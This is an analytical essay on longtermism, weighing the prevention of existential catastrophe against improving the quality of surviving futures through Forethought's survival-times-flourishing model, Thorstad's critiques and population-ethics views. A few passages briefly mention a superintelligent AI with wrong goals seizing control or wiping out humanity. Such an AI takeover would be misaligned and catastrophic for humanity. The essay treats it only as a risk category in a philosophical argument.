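# Flourishing or survival: whether the quality of the long-term future deserves priority over preventing existential catastrophe

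## Survival, existential catastrophe and how the value of a future is measured

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important features of our most important choices. Most people who act on it have tried to prevent human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, expect a civilisation that survives to achieve only a small part of what it could. They conclude that improving the futures in which we survive matters about as much as survival, or more.

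### Parfit's two wars

Both camps can start from a comparison near the end of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He asked whether the first step or the second makes the greater difference. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater", though he expected most people to choose the step from peace to the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths.

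His reason was the length of the future. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we take its age as five thousand years, that is 1/200,000 of a billion years. Only the first war would leave survivors, whose descendants could live through the time still to come.

Parfit noted that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness and much more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would regret the loss of the highest achievements of these kinds, which lie in future centuries.

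Each of these reasons depends on a guess about how good the future would be. Utilitarians would count the loss of a billion years of history as great only if the people living then would have been happy, and those who value ideal goods would do so only if art, science and justice would have advanced. Parfit thought it "not irrational to have high hopes", at least for ethics, which he considered a very young subject, but he did not try to show that the survivors would fulfil those hopes.

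### From extinction to existential catastrophe

Parfit compared outcomes as if each were certain. Real choices mostly shift probabilities, so they are usually compared by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nonetheless argued that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might bring settlement forward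 by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length. He concluded that, for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The calculation assumes that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. That may be right, but it would establish only a minimum value for the future, not how far a surviving civilisation would exceed it.

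Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated that Earth alone could support about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length if a billion people lived on it at a time for a billion years. Cutting the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in a hundred million, would save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. He drew from this a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

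An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom sorted such events by their relation to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain:

- Humanity may die out before it gets there.
- It may survive and never get there, whether because it collapses for good or because progress stops.
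- It may get there in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- It may get there with good prospects and ruin them afterwards.

Only one of these classes requires, by definition, that anyone die. The standard example of an existential catastrophe without extinction is a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Billions of people may live under it for generations, but the better futures they might have had are gone. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls this "unrecoverable dystopia" and lists it beside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), add a case in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as we have conserved giant pandas.

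*Homo sapiens* could also disappear without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. If our descendants changed themselves so much that biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*, the species would be gone, but nothing would necessarily have been lost. Ord used the word similarly. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that he did not mean the word to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or our successors.

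Taken literally, the definition counts some good futures as existential catastrophes. If humanity settled permanently into a pleasant society that achieved a tenth of what was possible, it would have lost most of its potential and so suffered an existential catastrophe. This matters for the dispute because anyone working to improve good futures would then already be working on existential risk. However, Bostrom's word "dismally" suggests that he had worse outcomes in mind.

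MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) avoids the overlap by defining *surviving* as the probability that no event this century fixes the value of the future at or near zero. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The pleasant society then counts as survival with little flourishing, which seems the more natural description.

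### How the debate turned towards quality

The idea that more than survival may matter is nearly as old as Bostrom's classification. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), started from premises close to Bostrom's: humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and some of our actions can be expected to shape its course to a degree that is not ridiculously small. Beckstead concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. Those premises don't single out catastrophe, so a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good civilisation is over time other than a change in the probability of existential catastrophe, would also count. Bostrom replied in the same year that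 existential risk remains the more useful idea to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between.

For some years most attention stayed on catastrophe. Ord's book brought the subject to general readers in 2020. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended the stronger claim that long-run effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. They argued that this claim follows from a much broader set of moral and empirical views than Bostrom or Beckstead had used. MacAskill's book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), has one part on changes in values that might last and another on protecting civilisation from extinction, collapse and stagnation.

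David Thorstad attacked the argument at a different point. In *High risk, low reward* he granted the longtermists their ethics and questioned their arithmetic. His simplest model, which he took from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the whole future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, which is near Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, gains 0.1*v* whatever the level of risk, where *v* is the value of one century like ours. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than *v*, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

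People who think existential risk is high can assign astronomical value to survival only if they suppose that the danger is temporary, staying high for a few centuries and then becoming very low for good. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and finds it poorly supported, which is a serious objection for anyone who holds both views.

It does not clearly favour quality over survival, though. With the risk still at 20%, raising the value of every century by a tenth is worth 0.4*v*, four times as much as the one-off cut in risk. But cutting the risk in *every* century by a tenth is worth about 0.56*v*. In this model, the value of a change depends much more on how long its effect lasts than on whether it improves survival or quality.

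The "Better Futures" essays of 2025 centre on the comparison between survival and quality. MacAskill and Assadi, writing in 2026, present this as a further broadening of earlier concern about human extinction. Fear of nuclear winter in the late twentieth century led scientists and philosophers to think about extinction, and Bostrom then extended the concern to existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi would extend it again, to any event that might permanently settle the course of civilisation, including events that make the future somewhat better or worse without ruining it.

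Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, is more relaxed about the label. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he said that his choice between topics Forethought might work on rarely depends on longtermism, because the topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. That addresses how to choose topics in practice, but the claim that survival and the quality of the future are of similar importance still needs a way to measure both.

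### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve showing how well things are going for humanity at each moment, from now until the end. He takes the value of the future to be the area under this curve. Extinction ends the curve, a permanent tyranny lowers it towards the axis, and a lasting improvement raises it. The value of changing our trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one.

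The picture has no units, and it assumes that value adds up over time, which some moral views deny. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a more general measure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They set extinction at 0, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. They set a *best feasible future* at 1, defined as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A well-informed observer would give only a one in ten thousand chance to the future turning out better than that.

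On this scale, a *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 0.9 of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 0.5. Reaching either threshold adds no extra value. A step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.9 to 1.

But what could it mean to say that one future is half as good as another? Nobody has an instrument for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the numbers by gambles, so that a judgement about amounts becomes a judgement about which of two prospects is better. Take a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Its value is

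*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The value of any other future on the scale is the probability *p* at which a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p*, and extinction otherwise, would be exactly as good as having that other future for certain. A future is therefore worth less than 0.5 exactly when an even chance of a best feasible future or extinction is better than having that future for certain.

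MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a *common-sense utopia*, a free, peaceful and abundant society of a hundred billion happy people. Anyone who scores it below 0.5 must also hold that a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, would be better, since that gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious to them, although they go on to defend the view that most futures fall short. Defining value through such gambles makes their thesis harder to defend, but this is a merit of the definition, because it stops them from calling a future "less than half as good" merely because a bigger or better one is conceivable.

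The gambles are a way of ranking prospects, not a recommendation to gamble. A person may think a risky prospect is better and still think it wrong to impose a 40% chance of death on everybody alive, so someone whose moral view forbids this can still use the scale.

It does ask something of a moral view, however. The numbers exist only if the view's ranking of prospects obeys four conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

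- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

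A ranking that meets all four conditions can be represented by numbers that obey the rule of expected value. Once we set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, the ranking determines the numbers for all other outcomes, much as the freezing and boiling points of water determine the rest of the Celsius scale. Futures worse than extinction score below 0, and the rare future beyond the 99.99th percentile can score above 1.

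Some serious views fail the test. Someone may hold that a future of great art and a future of great justice are neither equal nor better or worse than each other, which violates completeness. Continuity rules out views on which one kind of good always takes priority over another. In the same book, Parfit discussed such a view, the Lexical View, on which no number of "Mediocre" lives could have as much value as one "Blissful" life. On this view, adding a mediocre life makes a world better, but on the natural way of extending the view to gambles, any chance of a blissful life, however tiny, would be better than that improvement, so no gamble exactly matches it. People with a special aversion to risk often reject independence. For people who hold any of these views, "half as good" may have no definite meaning, and they would have to restate any argument that relies on the fractions before they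 could judge it.

The fractions also depend on a moral view. A free and happy society that leaves other galaxies empty may score 0.95 for someone who thinks such a society is nearly as good as a future can be, and close to zero for someone who counts every empty galaxy as a loss. Estimating a future's value on this scale therefore partly requires deciding which moral view is right.

A future with a very low score could still contain real joy, freedom and discovery. Moorhouse made this point in the discussion thread, where he warned of a "missing mood" in this way of talking. He said that people who are told a future has a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible one are likely to picture something barren or hollow, yet our own world, even without its pain and injustice, might be achieving only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Suppose, purely for illustration, that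 common-sense utopia scores 0.001 and that a world like today's, continued for just as long, scores 0.00001. The utopia would then have a hundred times the value of today's world continued, but would still fall 99.9% short of the best feasible future.

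## The basic argument: the chance of surviving multiplied by the quality of what follows

The case for working on quality starts from a simple model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the expected value of the future is roughly the probability of surviving, S, times the expected quality of the future if we survive, F. If S is fairly high and F is low, most of the value still to be gained lies in raising F.

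### Why the two numbers multiply

Forethought defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The derivation leaves out everything before 2100, because a longtermist thinks that effects after that date decide which actions are best. What remains depends on whether civilisation survives this century:

EV = P(survival) × EV(future if we survive) + P(no survival) × EV(future if we do not).

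Extinction has the value 0, so the second term disappears.

Some of the civilisations that reach 2100 will die out soon afterwards, and others will last for something like a billion years. If nearly all value lies in the distant future, the short-lived ones are worth almost nothing by comparison, and Forethought drops them too. That leaves three factors:

EV ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival in later centuries, given survival in this one) × EV(future if we survive both).

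MacAskill and Trammell then assume that nothing we do now changes the middle factor. They leave it out because multiplying every option's value by the same number doesn't change which option is better, or by what ratio. The first factor is S and the last is F.

Survival here means avoiding any future with a value "near zero", which Forethought takes to be between −0.001 and 0.001. Defining it as avoiding a value of exactly zero would be too narrow, because few disasters short of extinction would have exactly that value. Even a hostile AI that took over the world might leave something of worth behind, so most work on preventing AI takeover would count as work on quality, making the comparison unfair.

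Any cut-off of this kind has odd results. A permanent dictatorship worth 0.0005 counts as a failure to survive, while one worth 0.002 counts as survival with very little flourishing. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a repost of the same text with its notes, concedes that this can be unintuitive and says he could not think of a better division. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering lie far below zero, so they lower F and do not affect S. Anyone who believes that today's world, continued indefinitely, would achieve a hundred-thousandth of what is possible must class that future as a failure to survive, even if nobody dies.

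The model also takes F to be positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, raising S would do harm.

### What the arithmetic gives

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of a best feasible one. MacAskill (2025) uses these values of S and F as an illustration in *Better Futures* and describes them as close to his own views.

- Removing all the risk raises this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02.
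- Raising F to 1 and leaving the risk alone gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would also bring the value of the future to 0.1, so that small improvement is worth as much as eliminating every risk of a near-zero future this century.

Solving both problems would gain the full 0.92 at stake, which is 0.18 more than the sum of the gains from solving each one alone.

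The same comparison works for partial progress. Closing a fraction *k* of the survival gap gains *k*(1 − S)F, and closing the same fraction of the flourishing gap gains *k*S(1 − F). Dividing the second by the first gives

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

This ratio is the odds of survival divided by the odds that correspond to F. If S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the ratio is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever S is greater than F. The table gives the ratio for this example and for the three pairs of values that Forethought uses to mark out a reasonable range.

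| S | F | Gain from closing 1% of the survival gap | Gain from closing 1% of the flourishing gap | Ratio | Ratio if S and F each rise by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 | 99 |

For the last row, Forethought gives gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801. Those are the gains from closing each gap completely, so they are 100 times too large for a 1% reduction, but their ratio is correct.

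The last two columns differ so much because 1% of a large gap is a bigger step than 1% of a small one. When S is 0.99 and F is 0.01, closing 1% of the survival gap raises S by 0.0001, while closing 1% of the flourishing gap raises F by 0.0099. Forethought prefers the proportional measure because it fits Owen Cotton-Barratt's standard method of scoring a problem's scale separately from how hard the problem is to solve. That is reasonable, but because the measure leaves out difficulty, we can learn little from a ratio of 9,801 until somebody estimates how hard it is to close 1% of each gap.

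Forethought's summary is that, given the uncertainty about S and F, the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. It is hard to get that figure from the table. Suppose someone gives equal probability to Forethought's three pairs of values (every row except the second). Averaged over those three cases, the expected gain is about 0.0006 from closing 1% of the survival gap and about 0.0074 from closing 1% of the flourishing gap, which is 12 times as much. To reach 100, that person would have to give the first row a probability below 5%. MacAskill suggests that a chance of extreme ratios should raise the estimate, and it does raise the average of the ratios. But that average is a poor guide to action, because the most extreme ratios come from cases where survival work has almost nothing left to gain, and one can infer little from those cases about how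 much it gains in the others.

### Where S and F come from

There are at least some forecasts for S. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the forum post that announced the essays, cites estimates of extinction risk this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of people with strong forecasting records, along with Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe. The first two figures exclude AI takeovers that leave some people alive, so they overstate S in this model. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of the post, MacAskill said his own estimate of the risk is a little below 20%.

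Some readers thought this far too hopeful. One who works on AI alignment argued that nobody who looks closely can put the risk of disaster below 10%, and that people grow more pessimistic the longer they study the problem. Another replied that pessimists are more likely to enter the field, and that good forecasters often do better than specialists. A third, who had worked full-time in forecasting, had little faith in forecasts over such long periods.

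The disagreement matters less to the argument than it may seem. If F is 0.1, the ratio is still 9 when the chance of survival is 50%, and 2.25 when it is 20%. The two problems are equally large only when the chance of survival is 10%. MacAskill wrote that his argument fails for people with a very high estimate of the risk, which on these figures means above 90%.

F matters much more, and there are no comparable forecasts of it. If S stays at 0.8, an F of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4, an F of 0.8 gives 1, and an F of 0.95 makes survival nearly five times the larger problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach their low figures by arguing that great futures are a narrow target and that future people may not aim at it. Other estimates rest on similar reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. The author,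 a blogger who works for Forethought, adds a simple model with a 10% risk of extinction, a 10% chance that survivors achieve a near-best future, and a value of 1% for every other surviving future. F is then about 0.11, and the whole risk of extinction costs as much as a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in the survivors' chance of a near-best future. (The post says 1.9.)

The ratio of 36 follows if these guesses are about right, but the people who made them already find the argument persuasive.

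### Worlds that need rescuing

So far the calculation has assumed that a rescued civilisation would be as good as any other survivor. Trammell (2018) questions this in *Which World Gets Saved*, using a case in which we don't know whether humans can become permanently peaceful or will always return to war. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. Nuclear war mostly threatens violent civilisations, so preventing it is more likely to save a violent one, whose future may be worse. If that future were bad enough, the risk of a final war would act as a "fuse", ending the civilisation before its harm spread.

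Forethought illustrates the idea with a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%; if it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world was badly run and heading for catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, and the probability that it was well run and heading for catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The rescued world is therefore badly run with probability 0.19/0.20, or 95%, and its expected quality is

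0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Forethought concludes that raising S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The discount should be a little larger, because the model defines F as the quality of *surviving* futures, and well-run worlds survive more often. F averages about 12% across the worlds that survive without help, so the fall is from 12% to 1.9%. In this example, bringing every surviving world up to the ceiling would gain about 0.70, which is 185 times the 0.0038 gained by removing all the risk.

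This depends on how strongly danger and poor quality are correlated, and Forethought chose numbers that make the correlation very strong. If F were 13% in the well-run world and 7% in the badly run one, with the same risks, a rescued world would have an expected quality of 7.3%, compared with 10.7% for the worlds that survive without help, so survival work would lose about a third of its value.

Readers of Trammell's essay doubted the link between the risk of war and the quality of the future. Wars can start by accident, and an accidental war shows little about whether people are violent by nature. And if behaviour depends mostly on circumstances, a war that nearly happened this century is weak evidence about how people will live in a million years.

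The link could also run the other way. Forethought gives the example of the limit on how much capability a programmer could in principle get from a given amount of computation. If that limit is very high, AI may become dangerous quickly, which raises the risk of a takeover. But a civilisation that came through safely could also do more good with each computer it ran. In that case, worlds rescued from AI takeover would tend to have more to gain. Forethought thinks this effect is the weaker of the two but calls the matter debatable.

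Competition is another example. A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that rivalry among firms, scientists and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, while a world under one all-powerful ruler might be safer but worse. MacAskill answered that competition may serve people less well once AI has made most discoveries. He added that in a well-ordered world somebody else would probably have prevented the catastrophe anyway, so a world saved by your own effort is likely to be in poor shape. The second reply seems stronger. It is a reason to discount the value of survival work, though it doesn't support a fivefold discount.

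### Other species and other civilisations

If a pandemic killed every human and spared other animals, another species might evolve high intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth will remain habitable. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life would develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. Since the model includes the contribution of all intelligent life from Earth, S would be higher than the risk of human extinction suggests. This wouldn't apply to extinction caused by a hostile AI, which could presumably stop any successor from arising.

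Aliens complicate the sum in another way. Forethought gives about even odds that an alien civilisation would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Whatever the aliens would have achieved there has to come off the value of our own expansion. Let *f* be the expected value of our future if we ignore aliens, *f*\* the value of a best feasible future, and *A* the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Forethought assumes that the two civilisations would split those resources evenly and use them equally well on average, and that value grows in proportion to resources. Because the aliens lose half of what they would have had, it subtracts *fA*/2 from both values:

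F = (*f* − *fA*/2) / (*f*\* − *fA*/2).

If *f* is a tenth of *f*\* and *A* is one half, F falls from 10% to 7.7%. The subtraction removes a quarter of the expected value but only a fortieth of the best feasible value. Forethought's formula leaves out the resources we would lose to the aliens under the even split. If we subtract those as well, F is 6.9%, and the survival of Earth's civilisation adds only half as much to the universe as it would if there were no aliens.

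An AI that wiped us out and filled the galaxies with worthless machinery would also displace the aliens. Its effect on the universe would be very bad, not near zero, so read literally, the definition would count humanity as having "survived" and preventing the takeover as work on flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to strengthen the case for flourishing by relabelling that work. For this comparison, they measure value relative to a universe in which such an AI has taken over, so AI takeover again counts as a failure to survive.

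These adjustments rest on guesses about biology and astronomy that nobody can check yet, so they carry less weight than the basic ratio. They do favour flourishing, because each is a reason to think someone else might partly make up for our absence.

### If the danger never passes

The middle factor, the chance of surviving later centuries, was removed from the model early on. Several readers of the essays objected that surviving one century achieves little if the next is just as dangerous.

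The constant-risk model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* is a good test of this objection. At a risk of 20% per century, the future has an expected value of 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk adds only *v*. Raising the quality of every century by 25% adds the same amount, since 0.25 × 4*v* = *v*.

The two gains match because removing a 20% risk this century multiplies the chance of surviving this century and each later one by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The expected value of the whole future therefore rises by 25%, just as it would if every century were 25% better, whatever the later risks are. This is also why raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 matched removing all risk in MacAskill's example. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the future is worth about 641*v* and each change adds about 160*v*. MacAskill made the same general point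 when he replied that long-run risk lowers the value of both kinds of work equally.

His reply works only for improvements that begin at once. With a constant risk of 20% per century, civilisation has an 11% chance of lasting ten more centuries, so a 25% improvement that begins in the eleventh century gains about 0.11*v*. Removing this century's risk still gains *v*. Continuing risk therefore weakens the case for improving the use of distant galaxies more than it weakens the case for improving institutions in the near future.

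It also makes both kinds of work less valuable compared with helping people alive today. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would achieve. On their most favourable figures, cutting the biological risk by 1% in every century would buy a year of future life for about 13 cents. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with the roughly $100 that Thorstad assumes the best global health charities need to provide a year of life.

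A further difficulty is that Forethought's derivation treats futures that end early as worthless. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk has to be below about two in a million per century. If it stayed far above that level, nearly all the expected value would lie in futures that last for centuries or millennia, which the derivation leaves out. MacAskill and Trammell must therefore assume that the risk will fall to a very low level, as must people who assign astronomical value to survival.

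MacAskill thinks it probably will. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects wealth and technology to protect civilisation from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, and stable AI-enforced treaties to prevent wars of mass destruction. Shulman thinks we have a better than even chance of reaching such a state. Thorstad doubts one common reason for optimism, the settlement of other planets. Settlements would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century, and colonies in our own solar system would be little defence against a hostile superintelligence.

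The argument doesn't depend on Shulman's confidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, holds that it is reasonable to assign a probability of 5% or 10% to something securing our long-term survival. Compared with certainty, a 5% chance of a very long future divides the value of both survival and lasting improvements by 20, but both values are still astronomical and the ratio between them is unchanged.

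The assumption that we can't affect later risk is false, as MacAskill admits in a note. He thinks relaxing it would help his case, because the ways of making later centuries safer look more like work on flourishing. Wiser collective decisions, for example, would make the future both safer and better. This is plausible, though people who work on survival could also claim these projects as their own.

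### Which problem gets less attention

The case depends on how many people are already working on a problem as well as on its scale, because the first million dollars spent usually achieves more than the thousandth.

Existential risk gets little attention for its size, but Forethought expects that to change, because most people very much want to stay alive. The United States government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per "statistical life". At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of dying is worth $10,000 to one person and about $3.4 trillion to a population of roughly 340 million, which fits Forethought's figure of more than $1 trillion. Nobody expects the government to spend that much, but frightening accidents could turn part of this hidden demand into money and political attention. Hardly any such demand exists for making good use of resources outside the solar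 system. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, counting both money and labour.

Some readers questioned the first half of this argument. One noted that people neglect many threats to their own lives and spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing. Another pointed out that a laboratory gains little by holding back if its rivals go ahead, so the risk can stay high even when everyone wants to live. MacAskill answered that most people will pay a great deal to avoid dying in the next ten years. That is true of dangers they recognise, so his reply depends largely on whether they recognise this one in time.

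The second half depends on what counts as work on flourishing. Bentham's Bulldog says that only about ten people aim specifically at a near-best future, but allows that other work, such as a campaign for justice, may make one more likely. Millions of people defend democracy, run schools or try to reduce cruelty to animals, and any of that might improve the long-run future. MacAskill and Trammell accept that fear of authoritarian rule is widespread, but reply that some problems within a popular cause are still neglected, such as military coups carried out with AI. Their guess of 10 to 100 is therefore believable for particular projects of this sort, but much less so for flourishing as a whole.

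They also guess that progress on flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder than progress on survival, which would cancel the advantage from neglect and leave only the difference in scale. With their hundredfold estimate of scale, flourishing would be a much higher priority. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark of priority as Survival", and MacAskill says he goes no further because it is uncertain how much anyone can achieve. His caution seems right, because if the difference in scale is twelvefold, as in the equal weighting of Forethought's three cases, and progress is ten times harder than they guess, the two problems have about equal priority.

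## The moral assumptions: future people, suffering and duties to the living

The calculations so far assume that a future full of good lives is better than no future at all. Many philosophers deny this or accept it only with conditions. Their reasons affect the value of survival and the value of quality differently, so rejecting the ethics behind the "Better Futures" essays may move someone either away from the essays' conclusion or closer to it.

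### Consequences and moral facts

MacAskill says that the argument requires neither consequentialism nor moral realism. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. The argument requires only the weaker claim that outcomes matter, so someone who also believes in rights, promises and special duties can treat the comparison between flourishing and survival as one consideration among several. The argument would not apply to a view on which no outcome is better or worse than another. MacAskill doubts that any such view is plausible, because nearly everyone wants to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

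However, a person can rank the two futures in that example without accepting the fractions on which F depends. Wolfendale's *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, raises this difficulty about comparing whole futures. We can compare some obligations by counting, as when we can save either one person or ten, but keeping a promise and preventing a harm have no common unit.

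Moral realism is the view that some facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks. Antirealists deny this, but they can restate the argument by replacing "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I would have after an ideal process of reflection". The gambles that define the scale then reflect those preferences, and the formula S × F stays the same.

The restated F belongs to a particular person, though. Two antirealists may assign 0.9 and 0.01 to the same prospect without either making a mistake, and they would then disagree about priorities even if they agreed on every fact. (Realism may also affect how far future people are likely to agree with one another, which is a separate matter.)

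### Adding up lives

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If *N* people would live with an average wellbeing of *w*, the value is *Nw*, and extinction would lose all of it. Raising everyone's wellbeing by a tenth for as long as civilisation lasts would gain 0.1*Nw*, a tenth of what extinction would lose. So anyone who values survival because of the number of future lives must also value lasting improvements to those lives, in proportion to the wellbeing they add.

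The total view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. In another review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) replied that many philosophers still regard the total view as a non-starter. Plant also objected to MacAskill's describing his premises to general readers as simple and uncontroversial.

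Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by counting each life's contribution as its wellbeing minus some positive level *c*, so a pleasant life below *c* makes the world worse. Plant points out that a higher *c* weakens the case for longtermism if future lives are generally good. It weakens the case for survival much more than the case for quality, as a simple example shows. Suppose everyone has a lifetime wellbeing of 10 in the future we expect and 100 in the best feasible future, and both futures contain the same number of people. F is then (10 − *c*) / (100 − *c*). With S at 0.8, the ratio between the two problems changes with *c* as follows.

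| Critical level | F | Scale of the flourishing problem relative to the survival problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 0.10 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 72 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 360 |
| 10 | 0 | Survival adds nothing |
| 12 | −0.023 | Survival does harm |

The gain from raising everyone from 10 to 100 is the same in every row, because the critical level cancels out when we subtract one future from the other. A higher critical level lowers only the value of surviving. MacAskill accepts a low but positive level as a compromise between theories he is unsure about. Even a low level could matter a great deal if the future contains many digital beings that run for only a few minutes to perform a task. Each might be happy throughout its existence and still have too little total wellbeing to reach the critical level, in which case a future full of them would be worse than extinction.

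### Whether survivors would make up the numbers

In comparing the two nuclear wars, Parfit assumes that the survivors of a lesser disaster could repopulate the world. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) tested this assumption against standard economic models of how many children people have.

Alexandrie and Eden compare dangers by a "long-term value ratio", the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a disaster divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. For extinction this is 100/100, or 1. A disaster that killed half the people alive but reduced the long-run total by only 10% would have a ratio of 0.2. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already spend money on each danger until another dollar spent on any of them would do the same good for people now alive. A donor who cares equally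 about later generations then does the most good by reducing the dangers with the highest ratios, and extinction is the single best target only if every other danger has a ratio below 1.

Whether it does depends on the model:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster the survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until numbers return to the old limit, so the ratio is below 1.
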